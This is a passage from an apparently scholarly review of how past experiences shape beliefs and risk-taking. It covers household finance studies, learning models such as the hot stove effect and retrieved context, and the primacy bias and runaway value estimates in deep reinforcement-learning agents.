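Of the people who estimated future share returns in 2007, 27% declined to do so in 2009. People who gave no estimate in 2009 shifted more than others towards saying they wanted no investment risk, but they were no more cautious in the two-door gamble. Answers to the investment risk question therefore seem to reflect uncertainty about the market as well as preferences, so the gamble is the better measure of preferences.

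But even a gamble with known odds may not isolate preferences. Someone who doesn't mind risk, but acts as if the prize had only a 15% chance, would also settle for €1,500. They might correctly say the odds are fifty-fifty and still be unable to stop thinking about the empty room. Guiso and colleagues accept that fear could make a loss feel worse or make it more prominent in people's minds.

To test whether fear alone could produce such a large change, they ran an experiment with 249 students at Northwestern University. About half watched five minutes of a torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*, then all answered the same questions about risk. Those who had watched it would give up $672 (27%) more to avoid the gamble than those who had not. The whole effect came from students who disliked horror films, whose average rose from $2,124 to $3,256, while the average for the others hardly changed.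 The film contained no information about the economy, so beliefs about shares or jobs can't easily explain the effect.

The Italian study has no comparison group, since everyone in it lived through the crisis. The gamble was hypothetical and the answers were noisy. In 2007 about a third of customers seemed to enjoy risk, and the correlation between the two measures of risk aversion was only 0.12. Guiso and colleagues also mention a study in which Martin Weber, Elke Weber and Alen Nosić surveyed customers of an English online broker several times from September 2008. By the following March these customers were taking fewer risks, but their measured attitudes to risk had not changed. Guiso and colleagues suggest that the English survey began too late, when people were already alarmed.

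Nobody knows how long the Italians' caution lasted, which is a more serious gap for experience effects. The euro crisis began soon after the second survey, so even a third survey couldn't have isolated the effect of the 2008 crash.

### Can a picture of a crash make people cautious?

*Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment, which avoids the problem of a missing comparison group. The researchers recruited 162 finance professionals at a trade fair in Switzerland. A computer randomly showed each of them a chart of either a booming or a crashing market and asked how they would invest in such conditions. This technique, called priming, is meant to bring an idea to mind without changing anything else.

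The professionals then divided 200 Swiss francs between a safe account and a bet with a 50% chance of paying two and a half times the stake. One in five received real money based on their choices. Those who had seen the boom put 57.7% into the bet, and those who had seen the crash put in 45.2%.

Cohn and colleagues also offered a bet with unknown odds. The gap between the two groups was slightly smaller (50.3% against 41.9%) than on the bet with known odds, though it should have been larger if the charts had worked by changing expectations. The two groups also made similar guesses about the odds. People who had seen the crash reported more fear, and in a separate experiment, participants took fewer risks while expecting painful electric shocks.

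Other researchers have not been able to reproduce the main result outside the finance industry. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, repeated the experiment with students and found no effect of the charts on investment, no consistent emotional reaction and no link between fear and investment. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, also found no systematic effect in a series of experiments with more than 1,900 people. Participants took more risk the better they felt in general, which is not specific evidence for a role of fear. Masters (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, also casts doubt on some of the claimed links between specific emotions and risk-taking.

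Finance professionals may differ from other people, since a chart of a crash could well frighten people more if their jobs depend on the market. In the original experiment, those who traded often reacted slightly more strongly, though the difference was not statistically significant. But most evidence on experience effects concerns ordinary households, and for them the failed replications matter more than the original study. The replications remove what looked like the cleanest demonstration that fear of a crash changes people's willingness to take risks. They are not evidence that a real crash leaves preferences unchanged, because a chart is a very weak substitute for one.

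### Spending less after hard times

In *Scarred Consumption*, Malmendier and Shen (2024) find that people who have lived through high unemployment spend significantly less, even years later, than others with similar incomes and jobs. They also remain pessimistic about their future finances. Part of the evidence comes from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same American families for decades.

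In the 2019 version, Malmendier and Shen report that past experience of unemployment was unrelated to people's actual future income, once they had controlled for the usual influences on spending. This is evidence against the explanation that people are right to be pessimistic, and sensibly spend less, because workers who lose a job often earn less for years afterwards.

These people's savings support this. Suppose two households each take home $50,000 a year, and one spends $1,000 less a year because it expects hard times. It will use up the extra savings if the hard times come, but if they never do, it will have an extra $20,000 after twenty years, even without interest. Malmendier and Shen find that people with worse experiences build up more wealth. They also simulate how households would save over a lifetime if they had trouble borrowing, or if unemployment had permanently damaged their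 earnings or job prospects. None of these simulations produces the link between past unemployment and lower spending, but a model in which people learn from experience does.

This is good evidence that the extra saving is not simply a response to lower income, but weaker evidence that beliefs explain all of it. People who had come to dread being short of money, like the woman with a year's pay in the bank, would also spend less and build up wealth while their incomes stayed normal. The reason to favour beliefs is that the people who save more also say they expect their finances to get worse. Still, pessimism and a stronger dislike of risk could both contribute, and we couldn't tell how much each does from spending and wealth alone.

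### Good and bad memories of communism

Feelings may also affect which lesson people take from an experience. Malmendier describes research on "emotional tagging", which suggests that people better remember events that aroused strong feelings. Laudenbach and colleagues found that East Germans with fond memories of communism favoured companies from communist countries over American ones, which Giuliano and Spilimbergo see as support for this idea.

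A general change in risk aversion can't easily explain this pattern, because it should make people buy more or fewer shares of every kind, and these investors chose one kind over another. People with fond memories may expect companies from communist countries to earn more, a belief they could correct by reading company accounts. Or they may have a preference for owning part of such a company, whatever it earns. Their political views may also explain both the memories and the investments, because East Germans' feelings about communism weren't randomly assigned.

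### Telling them apart

Survey questions about attitudes seldom separate beliefs from preferences, and researchers have interpreted similar answers in opposite ways. Giuliano and Spilimbergo give the example of support for redistribution. Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal found that immigrants' children tend to share the views of their parents' home country, which seems to reflect preferences. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's study of East and West Germans has the word "preferences" in its subtitle, but Giuliano and Spilimbergo take its results as implicit support for an explanation based on beliefs, because the political system people lived under had changed their views.

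Combining people's investments with their stated expectations is better, since Merton's formula then gives their risk aversion. For someone with 25% in shares, an expected extra return of 3% implies a risk aversion of 3, and 6% implies 6. But this works only if people keep their investments up to date. Suppose an investor with 50% in shares lowers her forecast from 6% to 3% and doesn't get around to selling. Her calculated risk aversion then falls from 3 to 1.5, so she seems more willing to take risks even though only her forecast has changed.

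Expectations are also hard to measure. Guiso and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest amounts that €10,000 in a share fund might be worth after a year. They discarded 133 of 470 answers because the *highest* amount was under €3,000, which suggests that many people had misunderstood the question. An average forecast also may not reflect people's worst fears. Maggiori and colleagues found that investors who expect lower returns also tend to think a rare disaster is more likely, so a survey should ask about both.

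People may also know the right odds but not use them. Malmendier describes investors who understand the value of holding a broad range of shares but, after losing money, keep all their savings in fixed-interest accounts. Economists could call this an unusual way of forming beliefs or a limit on people's thinking, and she thinks the choice is largely a matter of labelling. The distinction matters in practice, however, because new information can't correct a person's forecast if it is already right.

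The evidence for lasting effects is stronger for beliefs than for preferences. The studies that most clearly suggest a change in preferences measured people within minutes of a film or chart, or within a year of a crash. A better study would follow the same people for many years, through a shock that hit some of them much harder than others, as Finland's depression did. Researchers would regularly ask them what returns they expected and how likely they thought a crash was, and offer them gambles with known odds for real money.

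Researchers could also try to correct people's beliefs by giving a random half of the group convincing evidence about share returns and repeating it so that the effect didn't fade. They could handle the paperwork for anyone who wanted to invest. If people with bad experiences then gave the same forecasts as everyone else but still held fewer shares, pessimism about returns could not explain the difference. Researchers could test an artificial agent similarly by checking whether it keeps taking an action after learning that the action no longer leads to reward.

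The researchers could test what kind of preference was left by offering two bets with identical odds and prizes and calling one of them a share fund. People who had come to dislike risk should turn down both. If people turned down only the share fund, they would either dislike shares as such or not believe the stated odds, and asking for their own estimate of the odds would help show which.

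## Why can an early lesson outlast contrary evidence?

A person who lived through a stock market crash at 25 will usually have seen many good years for shares by 60. If people simply averaged their experiences, the crash would gradually matter less, but some lessons seem to last longer than that, or to return after fading. This may be because good years provide little evidence about crashes, because people stop gathering evidence, because something reminds them of the crash, or because they learn more from the results of their own choices than from the market as a whole. All of these explanations could apply to the same person, but what would change that person's mind depends on which ones do.

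### Rare disasters and calm years

Suppose an investor isn't sure whether the chance of a market collapse is 1% or 4% a year. Under Bayes' rule, a collapse multiplies her odds in favour of the higher figure by four. Each year without one multiplies them by 0.96/0.99, lowering them by about 3%. It therefore takes about 45 calm years to offset a single collapse, so it would be rational for her to stay worried for decades. Calm years also give her no evidence about how bad the next collapse would be.

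Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *The market price of risk and the equity premium*, apply this kind of learning to the Great Depression. They start from Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's suggestion that the Depression made Americans more afraid of economic instability. In their model, a single consumer represents the whole population. She starts out too pessimistic and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Her pessimism fades because the economy is safer than she thinks. But in the 2005 working paper, they found settings at which it fades slowly enough to produce a substantial equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets.

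*Discussion of "The Market Price of Risk and the Equity Premium"* (Ellison, 2006) gives figures that help to show why an early lesson can take so long to unlearn. In estimates for the United States from 1890 to 1994, consumption grows by 2.3% in a good year and falls by 6.8% in a bad one. A good year has a 97.8% chance of leading to another, and a slump has a 51.5% chance of lasting another year. The consumer of 1935 assumes the same two growth rates but thinks that slumps come more often and last longer than they do. The estimates imply that slumps begin almost 50 years apart and last about two years, on average. Every good year gives her a little evidence about how often slumps begin, but she can learn how long they last only during one.

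Malmendier describes a related model by Julian Kozlowski, Laura Veldkamp and Venky Venkateswaran, in which a financial crisis changes people's views about tail risk, the risk of rare, extreme events. An event worse than anything on record should have the largest effect, because people have no similar observations to compare it with and the calm years that follow give them little evidence about such extremes.

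This explanation has most trouble with the differences that the household studies found between cohorts in the same year. If people learn this way, anyone who knows the historical record should share the fear, because someone born in 1950 who has read about the Depression has much the same evidence as someone who lived through it. Malmendier adds that the explanation doesn't account for why experts show experience effects, or why bad years for shares don't affect people's bond investments if the two risks are correlated.

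A model with a single consumer also can't include disagreement between people. In *Investor experiences and financial market dynamics*, Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) instead model overlapping generations who don't follow Bayes' rule and give extra weight to events in their own lifetimes. In their model, people trade more when differences in experience make the generations disagree more. They find that trading in US shares was indeed unusually heavy when the generations' market histories differed most.

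Disaster learning therefore explains a fear shared by a whole society better than one that depends on a person's age. It could help explain the extra effect of crash years that Ampudia and Ehrmann found among European households, since a crash is evidence about rare, extreme losses. But under this explanation, people who know about the crash without having lived through it should respond to it too.

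### Avoidance that stops learning

A person can also stay wrong because they have stopped collecting the evidence that would correct them. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on one, hot or cold.

Suppose an option gives +3 or −2 with equal chance, an average gain of 0.5 per draw. A learner keeps choosing it until their running total is negative, then quits for good. Half of all learners lose 2 on the first draw and quit. The other half have 3, but a quarter of them lose the next two draws, which brings their total to −1, and they quit too. After three draws, five in eight learners have quit.

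| Position after three draws | Share of learners | Average payoff they have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Quit after the first draw | 1/2 | −2 |
| Quit after the third draw | 1/8 | −0.33 |
| Still playing, with a total of 4 | 1/4 | +1.33 |
| Still playing, with a total of 9 | 1/8 | +3 |

If the learners all judge the option by what they have seen, their average estimate is −0.33, although the option's true value is +0.5. Some people in the table are too optimistic, but they will discover their mistake because they keep playing. Those who are too pessimistic stop playing, so they have no way to discover theirs. In the long run, about three-quarters of learners quit.

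Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who pursues what looks good and avoids what looks bad corrects overestimates but not underestimates. He extends the argument to people who choose an option less often when they think it is inferior, without abandoning it. They gather less information about that option, so their mistakes about it last longer.

None of these learners dislikes risk, but an observer might conclude that most of them do because they turned down a gamble with a positive average payoff. Denrell and March offer the hot stove effect as an alternative to explaining such caution by people's character or culture. Quitting can also be reasonable, because a learner who doesn't know the odds has to risk further losses to learn more. Even a careful learner will sometimes give up on a good option after a bad start.

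Showing people their forgone payoffs, meaning what the option would have paid if they had chosen it, would correct the mistake. Suppose the learners who quit still see every draw, update their totals and come back when the total is no longer negative. Half of those who quit after the first draw would be back after the second, with a total of +1. After 50 draws, only about 6% of all learners would have a negative total, and that share would keep shrinking.

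The effect should therefore be strong where people learn only by trying and weak where everyone can see the results. It should be weak for share prices, because anyone who sold in a crash can read about the recovery in the news, although they may have stopped looking. Inflation is even harder for the theory to explain, because nobody can avoid seeing prices, yet the inflation people have lived through still affects their forecasts.

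The hot stove effect also implies that the effects of bad experiences should last longer than those of good ones, since only people with bad experiences stop learning. Malmendier notes that research on experience effects has not found this asymmetry, and that good experiences encourage people to take a risk, much as bad ones discourage them. This gives reason to doubt that avoidance explains most of the results for shares, inflation and unemployment. Avoidance may matter more for choices whose results are private, such as starting a business or trusting a financial adviser.

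### Memories that return with a cue

An old lesson may also seem to disappear for years and then come back. *A Retrieved-Context Theory of Financial Decisions* (Wachter and Kahana, 2019) accounts for this using a theory psychologists developed to explain how people remember lists of words. When people recall a word from a list, they often next recall a word that was near it, even if the two are unrelated in meaning. Similarly, when a person recalls an item, their brain activity resembles the activity recorded when they first saw that item and when they saw its neighbours.

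In the theory, a person's context is a state of mind that changes gradually with what they experience. Each new event brings back the contexts in which the person met similar events before, and these mix with the present one:

new context = (1 − ζ) × previous context + ζ × context brought back by the event

The number ζ (zeta), between 0 and 1, determines how far a single event can shift the person's state of mind, or context. The person then stores the event in memory together with the new context. They judge what will happen next from whatever their current context brings to mind.

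In 1929 an American sees banks and the stock market in trouble. Mass unemployment follows in 1930, while part of the 1929 context is still present, so memory links the unemployment to that context too. If another bank fails decades later, the person recalls the 1929 context and, through it, the unemployment. They now expect a depression because mass unemployment once came soon after bank trouble, even if they never reasoned that bank failures cause depressions.

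Wachter and Kahana's theory has something in common with the selective-recall model of inflation forecasts, but in that model the old episode has to resemble the present. In theirs, it only has to have happened close in time to something that does. Their theory also has a second step: when a market loss makes someone think of a depression, they store that thought as if it were partly a new experience of one, which explains why the link between the two can survive contrary evidence.

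Suppose a person remembers five market losses, one of which came with a depression. Whenever shares fall, she gives a depression a 20% chance. She goes through ten more losses, none of which leads to a depression. An accurate record would now contain 14 ordinary losses and one depression, which would lower her estimate to 6.7%. But each time shares fell, she thought of a depression with a strength of 20%, so her memory added 0.8 of an ordinary loss and 0.2 of a depression. Her memory now holds the equivalent of 12 ordinary losses and three depressions, so her estimate is still 20%.

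That is the extreme case, with ζ equal to 1. When ζ is lower, the memory also takes in some of the context from the calmer times before each loss, and the link weakens. If ζ is 0.5 and the person was thinking of unrelated things before each loss, 75% of the original context comes back at the second loss, 55% at the fourth and 35% at the tenth. The weakening depends on the number of losses and not on the years between them, so someone who goes thirty years without a loss remembers the depression at the next one as clearly as if no time had passed.

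Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, fear of disasters declines a little every year and rises again only with relevant news. Wachter and Kahana use their theory to explain why share prices fell so sharply after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. After many calm years, the investors in their model have stopped thinking about depressions and assign them zero probability. If ζ is 0.3 and depressions make up half of what the context of a banking crisis brings to mind, Lehman's failure immediately raises that probability to 15%. A second period of crisis raises it to 25.5%. When normal conditions return, some fear remains, because investors have been thinking about depressions in the meantime and now associate them with more ordinary times as well.

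Very few investors in 2008 could remember 1929, which is a problem for this example. Someone who was 10 when the market crashed would have been 89. If Lehman's failure reminded people of the Depression, it must mostly have reminded them of what they had read or heard about it. The theory could allow for this, but then it would no longer explain why living through an event has more effect than reading about it.

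A fairer test is whether a reminder that carries no news can change people's expectations. Wachter and Kahana mention a study by Cuculiza and colleagues in which financial analysts' earnings forecasts became more negative on the anniversaries of terrorist attacks. Anniversaries are predictable, so they give analysts no new information about company profits. This supports the idea that a cue can renew a memory's influence, but it doesn't show that the person has to store the memory again for that influence to last.

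The theory also offers another explanation for Guiso and colleagues' horror-film experiment, which they took as evidence that fear can change preferences. In the retrieved-context model, the students' dislike of risk stays the same, and they know the gamble has even odds. But the film brings danger to mind, which makes them overestimate the chance that something else will go badly wrong in their lives. A person who expects trouble elsewhere has good reason to avoid an extra risk. Asking the students how likely they thought an accident or job loss was could help decide between the two explanations.

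Christoffersen and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against this kind of memory. It implies that memories should come back most easily in the setting where they were formed, but the finance professionals they studied drew on returns from their private lives when making forecasts at work. This objection is weak because the returns were on the same share index in both settings, and the index itself could have cued the memories. A more serious limitation is that Wachter and Kahana assume the link between losses and depressions at the start of their investment example. They explain how such a link could arise, but a full simulation of a lifetime would leave memory more cluttered than the example requires.

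### Learning only from one's own choices

In the explanations so far, a mistaken belief or an unwelcome memory keeps the person away from shares. *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior* (Barberis and Jin, 2026) shows that an old loss can affect how a person invests without changing what they expect from the market.

Their investor chooses each year what percentage of her money to hold in shares, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. She makes the choice partly by model-free learning, like the robot in the corridor, so she keeps a stored value for each of the eleven percentages. At the end of the year, she updates the value of the one she chose:

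new value = old value + α × (return on her portfolio + γ × highest stored value − old value)

The return is in logarithms, α (alpha) is the gain, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor that sets how much future returns count. The bracketed term is the reward prediction error, or how much better the year turned out than she expected. She then tends to choose the percentage with the highest value, but sometimes tries another.

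Barberis and Jin give an example in which α is 0.5 and all the values start at zero. The investor begins with 70% in shares, and the market falls by 17.4%. Her log return is −0.13, so the value of holding 70% drops to −0.065. She switches to 30%, the market rises by 18.3%, and the value of holding 30% goes up to 0.027. Over the next three years she holds 100%, 30% and 40%. The market gains 12.8% in one of those years, but the value of holding 70% is still −0.065 at the end because she has not tried it again.

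This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the investor sees what the market does every year. She doesn't use that information to revise the values she assigns to percentages she did not choose, apart from small changes to close neighbours such as 60% and 80%. Showing her the forgone payoffs would therefore not be enough to correct those values.

The other part of her decision comes from model-based learning, which does use them. She estimates how likely different market returns are and uses those estimates to work out what each percentage would earn. She gives each new return a probability of α and scales down the probabilities of all earlier returns so that the total stays at one. A good year for the market therefore raises the value she assigns to every percentage above zero, whatever she held that year. Her final choice depends on a weighted average of the two sets of values.

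A simplified version of the model, in which people hold either all shares or none, shows why the model-free part forgets so slowly. From the formula that Barberis and Jin prove, the weight on a past return shrinks each year by

α × chance of holding shares

In the model-based part, an old return loses a fraction α of its weight every year, or half if α is 0.5. In the model-free part, it loses a quarter a year if the investor holds shares half of the time, and only 5% a year if she holds them a tenth of the time. At 5% a year, the weight takes more than 13 years to halve.

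The full model behaves in the same way. Across 75 combinations of settings for each type of learning, the weight on past returns fell at an average rate of 0.07 a year for model-free learning, which halves it in about ten years, and 0.79 a year for model-based learning, which halves it in less than eleven months.

#### When the first returns count most

Although model-free learning forgets slowly, it usually still gives recent returns more weight than early ones, as it did in 73 of the 75 combinations. Early returns get more weight, a pattern called primacy weighting, in two situations. The first is when the investor rarely explores. Suppose she starts with 80% in shares and the market does well. She now values holding 80% above the other choices, so she keeps choosing it, and the luck of her first year still affects what she holds decades later. The second is when she generalises widely,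 so that a good result with 80% also raises the values of everything from 60% to 100%. She then has many attractive choices near her starting point and little reason to move away from it.

The investor in the model doesn't show this pattern under model-based learning. Each new return reduces the weight on all earlier ones by the same proportion, whatever she chose to hold, so her early choices can't keep her first returns from losing weight.

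Christoffersen and colleagues use this result to explain why finance professionals give so much weight to their first year at work. But their data are forecasts, which come only from the model-based part of Barberis and Jin's model. The explanation works only if making a forecast is itself the action that people learn to repeat, with accuracy as the reward.

#### How good is the evidence?

Laboratory evidence for model-free learning is fairly strong. Many studies have found that activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, tracks the reward prediction error. In an experiment by Dunne and colleagues, people played slot machines themselves and also watched others play. Activity in this region tracked the prediction error when they played but not when they watched, which could help explain why living through a loss differs from seeing it on a chart. Barberis and Jin also note some evidence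 that people can learn about actions they did not take, so the difference between experiencing and observing an outcome may be smaller outside the laboratory.

Studies of behaviour suggest the same thing. Charness and Levin had people choose between left and right, where winning on the left was a sign that the right would be better next time. People who had won on the left chose it again nearly half the time. Wachter and Kahana describe suggestive evidence from a real market, a study by Ramadorai and colleagues of investors who received newly issued shares by lottery. Investors whose shares did well went on to buy similar ones and to trade more in general. Because the lottery was random, skill can't explain the difference, but the winners may have changed their beliefs as well as their habits.

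Barberis and Jin point out that recent experience affects people's expectations much more than their investments. They fitted the weighting formula from the household studies to survey expectations from 1996 to 2011 and found a λ of about 37, compared with 1.3 for people's investments. For someone with 30 years of experience, this gives last year's return 72% of the weight in expectations but only 7% in investments. A person could therefore be optimistic about shares after one good year and still hold few of them.

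However, Malmendier and Nagel found that people's expectations also differ according to the returns they have lived through. This is hard to explain with Barberis and Jin's model, in which every cohort bases its beliefs on the same market history, including years before it started investing. Model-free learning in the model also starts only when a person enters the market, so someone who has never owned shares has no results of their own to learn from. But the household studies count market returns from birth and include many people who have never invested.

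Barberis and Jin estimate that model-free learning has 62% of the weight in investors' decisions. They chose this figure to fit three sets of results, including Malmendier and Nagel's, so the good fit to experience effects isn't independent support. Inattention could also explain some of the slow response. Models of inattention reproduce much of it, but they usually give more weight to the last return before a person starts investing than to the first return afterwards. The evidence on experience effects suggests the opposite.

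A better test would compare people who held different amounts of shares during the same boom. If people learn that the market does well, those who held few shares should want more. If they learn from their own choices, someone who held 20% in shares and earned a decent return should be content to stay there. Nobody has yet run this test, because it needs records of the same people's investments and returns over many years.

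### What does brain plasticity add?

Malmendier favours a more physical explanation. Learning changes the brain, so a mistaken belief may not come only from poor information or poor reasoning, as economists tend to assume. When one nerve cell repeatedly signals to another, the receiving cell develops more receptors, so a weaker signal can then get through. This strengthening can last a long time, and strong emotions seem to prolong it. London taxi drivers, who have to memorise the city's streets, have an enlarged hippocampus, a part of the brain important for navigation.

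This makes it less surprising that experts show experience effects, since knowing the statistics doesn't remove the connections that earlier events strengthened. It also suggests that an event's effect should depend on how often people encounter it and how strongly they feel about it, even if the information is the same. The finding that prices of frequently bought goods have an outsized effect on inflation forecasts fits this, though people may also think those prices are more informative.

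But any of the other explanations would also have to involve physical changes in the brain, so brain plasticity isn't an alternative to them. Reading a textbook account of a crash changes connections between nerve cells too. To predict how long a lesson will last, or whether a reminder, a forgone payoff or a forced trial would change it, we still need to know what the person has learned and what causes them to revise it.

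In experiments that Malmendier cites, Sharpe and colleagues found that a group of nerve cells that normally responds to rewards can start responding to unpleasant events, depending on what came before. If the same happens in people who live through a crisis, the experience might change how they learn from later events as well as what they believe. This would be different from a general decline in the ability to learn, which can also happen in neural networks. Nobody has yet linked such changes in nerve cells to how people invest or what they expect from the economy.

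## Do reinforcement-learning agents overweight their first data?

A reinforcement-learning agent that trains too heavily on its first experiences may learn badly from later ones. In 2022, researchers named this the primacy bias and attributed it to overfitting, which means fitting a small amount of data so closely that the result works badly on anything else. Later experiments suggest that the problem more often comes from value estimates that grow out of control, or from a network that has become hard to change. An agent with either problem isn't necessarily giving its early data more weight, and it may not be retaining anything it once learned to value.

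### The gain as a learning rate

A person revising an inflation forecast and a robot revising the value of a corridor can follow the same rule:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (new observation − old estimate)

In machine learning, the gain is the learning rate. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this rule in which the "new observation" is the reward the agent has just received plus its discounted estimate of the next situation's value. The agent therefore learns partly from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

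Which data count most depends on how the gain changes over time. If the gain is always one-tenth, each new observation takes a tenth of the weight away from all the earlier ones, so old data fade exponentially. If the gain is 1/t at the t-th observation, the estimate is a plain average. If it falls faster than that, say as 1/t², later observations hardly move the estimate. After T observations, the first one then has a weight of

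(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/T²) = (T + 1) / 2T

which never drops below a half. The table shows how much weight the first ten and the last ten of 100 observations have under each rule.

| Gain at the t-th observation | First ten | Last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/10 | 0.008% | 65% |
| 3.044/t (the estimate for US inflation forecasts) | 0.07% | 28% |
| 1/t | 10% | 10% |
| 1/t² | 92% | 0.1% |

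Finance professionals give extra weight to their first year at work, which would require a gain below 1/t. Reinforcement-learning agents often have a constant learning rate, so by this arithmetic their first data should have almost no weight by the end of training.

### Why neural networks need not follow the rule

If an agent keeps its values in a table, the gain is the fraction of an error that one update removes. In a neural network, the learning rate instead scales the change in the weights, and many estimates depend on the same weights. An update can therefore change the estimate for a situation the agent hasn't met for a long time, and the size of that change depends on the weights that earlier training produced.

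One thing that matters is how large the weights have become. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use the idea of an effective learning rate. For a network whose output stays the same when all its weights are multiplied by the same number, and for the simplest training method, it is

effective learning rate = learning rate / (size of the weights)²

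If the weights double in size during training, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter. A constant nominal learning rate can therefore behave like a falling gain.

Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that they train on repeatedly. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, and after each one it trains on one experience drawn at random from everything stored so far. On average, it will train about seven times on its 1,000th experience but less than once on its 500,000th. If the agent has a table and a constant gain, this alone would still leave its estimates close to a plain average of its experiences, rather than weighted toward the early ones. The latest updates would count most, and they draw on old and new experiences equally.

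Neural networks are better known for forgetting early data than for overweighting it. A network that learns one task and then trains only on another often becomes bad at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It was therefore surprising to find agents that seemed unable to overcome the effects of their first experiences.

### The priming experiment

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which one network estimates the value of actions and another chooses them. Normally, the agent updates its networks once per step. In the experiment, it collected 100 experiences and made 100,000 updates on those alone before resuming normal training. It still hadn't recovered after almost a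 million new experiences.

Nobody would train an agent like this in practice, but an agent trained in a milder way, with nine updates per step throughout, also performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a new agent of the same kind with fresh networks, which quickly approached the best possible performance.

This comparison is close to the fair test of an experience effect in a network, since both agents had the failing agent's data but their networks had trained on it differently. It also rules out the hot stove effect as a full explanation, because the failing agent's data was good enough to learn from, even though an agent that performs badly collects worse data. In another task, an agent made no progress even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts and stored those successes.

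### Resetting the network

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the agent's network to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. They tested this on three algorithms. For SPR, which learns Atari games, they reset the last of five layers every 20,000 steps. For SAC, they reset the entire networks every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which controls simulated robots from images, they reset the last three of seven layers, also every 200,000 steps.

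| Algorithm | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.380 (0.36 to 0.39) | 0.478 (0.46 to 0.51) |
| SAC | 501 (389 to 609) | 656 (549 to 753) |
| DrQ | 569 (475 to 662) | 762 (704 to 815) |

The scores are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. All three algorithms improved by a quarter to a third, though the intervals for SAC overlap. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. They made little difference on tasks that the agent could learn without them, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

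The agents recovered quickly after each reset because they kept their stored experiences. Their performance suffered badly when the buffer holding those experiences was emptied too. A freshly reset agent is a little like the learner in standard economic models, who has all the historical data but no personal experience.

A reset removes every fault in the layers it replaces, so its success doesn't show what was wrong with the old weights. Nikishin and colleagues noticed a fault other than overfitting in some runs, where the estimated values grew enormous and did not return to normal after hundreds of thousands of further steps.

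### Overfitting or runaway values?

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a robot finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 experiences and trained the agent on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. More priming delayed learning but did not prevent it.

The primed agents' value estimates were far too high even for the experiences they had trained on, which overfitting alone should not cause. The reward in these tasks is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so no action can be worth more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The agents' estimates could grow to many times a reasonable value.

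Bootstrapping helps explain this. To update its value estimate for a stored action, the agent uses its estimate for the action it would take next, which it may never have tried. If that second estimate is too high, the update raises the first. Because the estimates share weights, this can raise the second estimate too, and the cycle can repeat. The training method also uses momentum, which keeps moving the weights in the direction of recent updates. During priming the agent takes no actions, so it can't correct an overestimate by trying the action and getting less reward than expected, as Denrell's learners do.

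An inflated estimate can take a long time to unlearn even if the agent's learning has not slowed. The delivery robot needed seven fruitless trips to get from a value of 10 to below 5. It would need 116 to get below 5 if it started from a million.

To test their explanation, Hussing and colleagues first made the agent stay close to actions it had already tried, and the estimates grew much less. They then rescaled the output of the last hidden layer to a fixed length, so that large values could not build up in the earlier layers. The agent then began learning at once, even after 100,000 priming updates. Across a set of standard tasks, rescaling with eight updates per step did about as well on average as resets with 32 updates per step.

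At 32 updates per step, runaway values appeared at arbitrary points in ordinary training, so they aren't specific to the first data either. Resetting the networks still gave a further improvement after rescaling, so runaway values are only part of the problem. Hussing and colleagues therefore only partly question the original explanation.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, used random noise to test whether agents overfit to their early experiences. If an agent weights all its experiences equally, noise that averages zero should largely cancel out. If it gives too much weight to the first ones, their noise will do lasting harm, and resets should help more as the noise increases. When they added noise to what SAC agents observed in three robot tasks, the advantage of resets across the tasks grew with the noise.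 But it did not grow when they added noise to the agents' actions instead, and on one of the harder tasks the advantage disappeared at the highest level of observation noise.

Diverging value estimates could also explain the result. On the task where ordinary SAC's performance fell most, observation noise made its value estimates diverge. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping these estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early, noisy data. They didn't test the mechanism directly, and they ran each setting only five times.

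### Measuring the influence of old experiences

*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how much early data count. Measuring each experience's influence by deleting it and retraining the agent would take too much computation, because an agent may have hundreds of thousands of experiences. Hiraoka and colleagues instead assigned each experience a random half of the network and trained only that half on it. They could then compare how well the two halves predicted the experience's value.

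In four simulated walking tasks, old experiences increasingly had the most influence on value estimates as training went on. Hiraoka and colleagues interpret this as a primacy bias, but they found no clear sign of the same pattern in the network that chooses actions.

The result on values may have a less worrying explanation. An agent that has learned to walk no longer falls over in the ways it did at first, so its early experiences may be its only evidence about those situations. They would then strongly influence its estimates for those situations without affecting how it values walking now. The measure records how much each experience influences the agent's prediction for that same experience, so it can't distinguish this case from overfitting.

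### Networks that stop learning

Klein and colleagues describe a general shift in the research from early overfitting to faults that researchers can measure inside the network. These faults are associated with a loss of plasticity:

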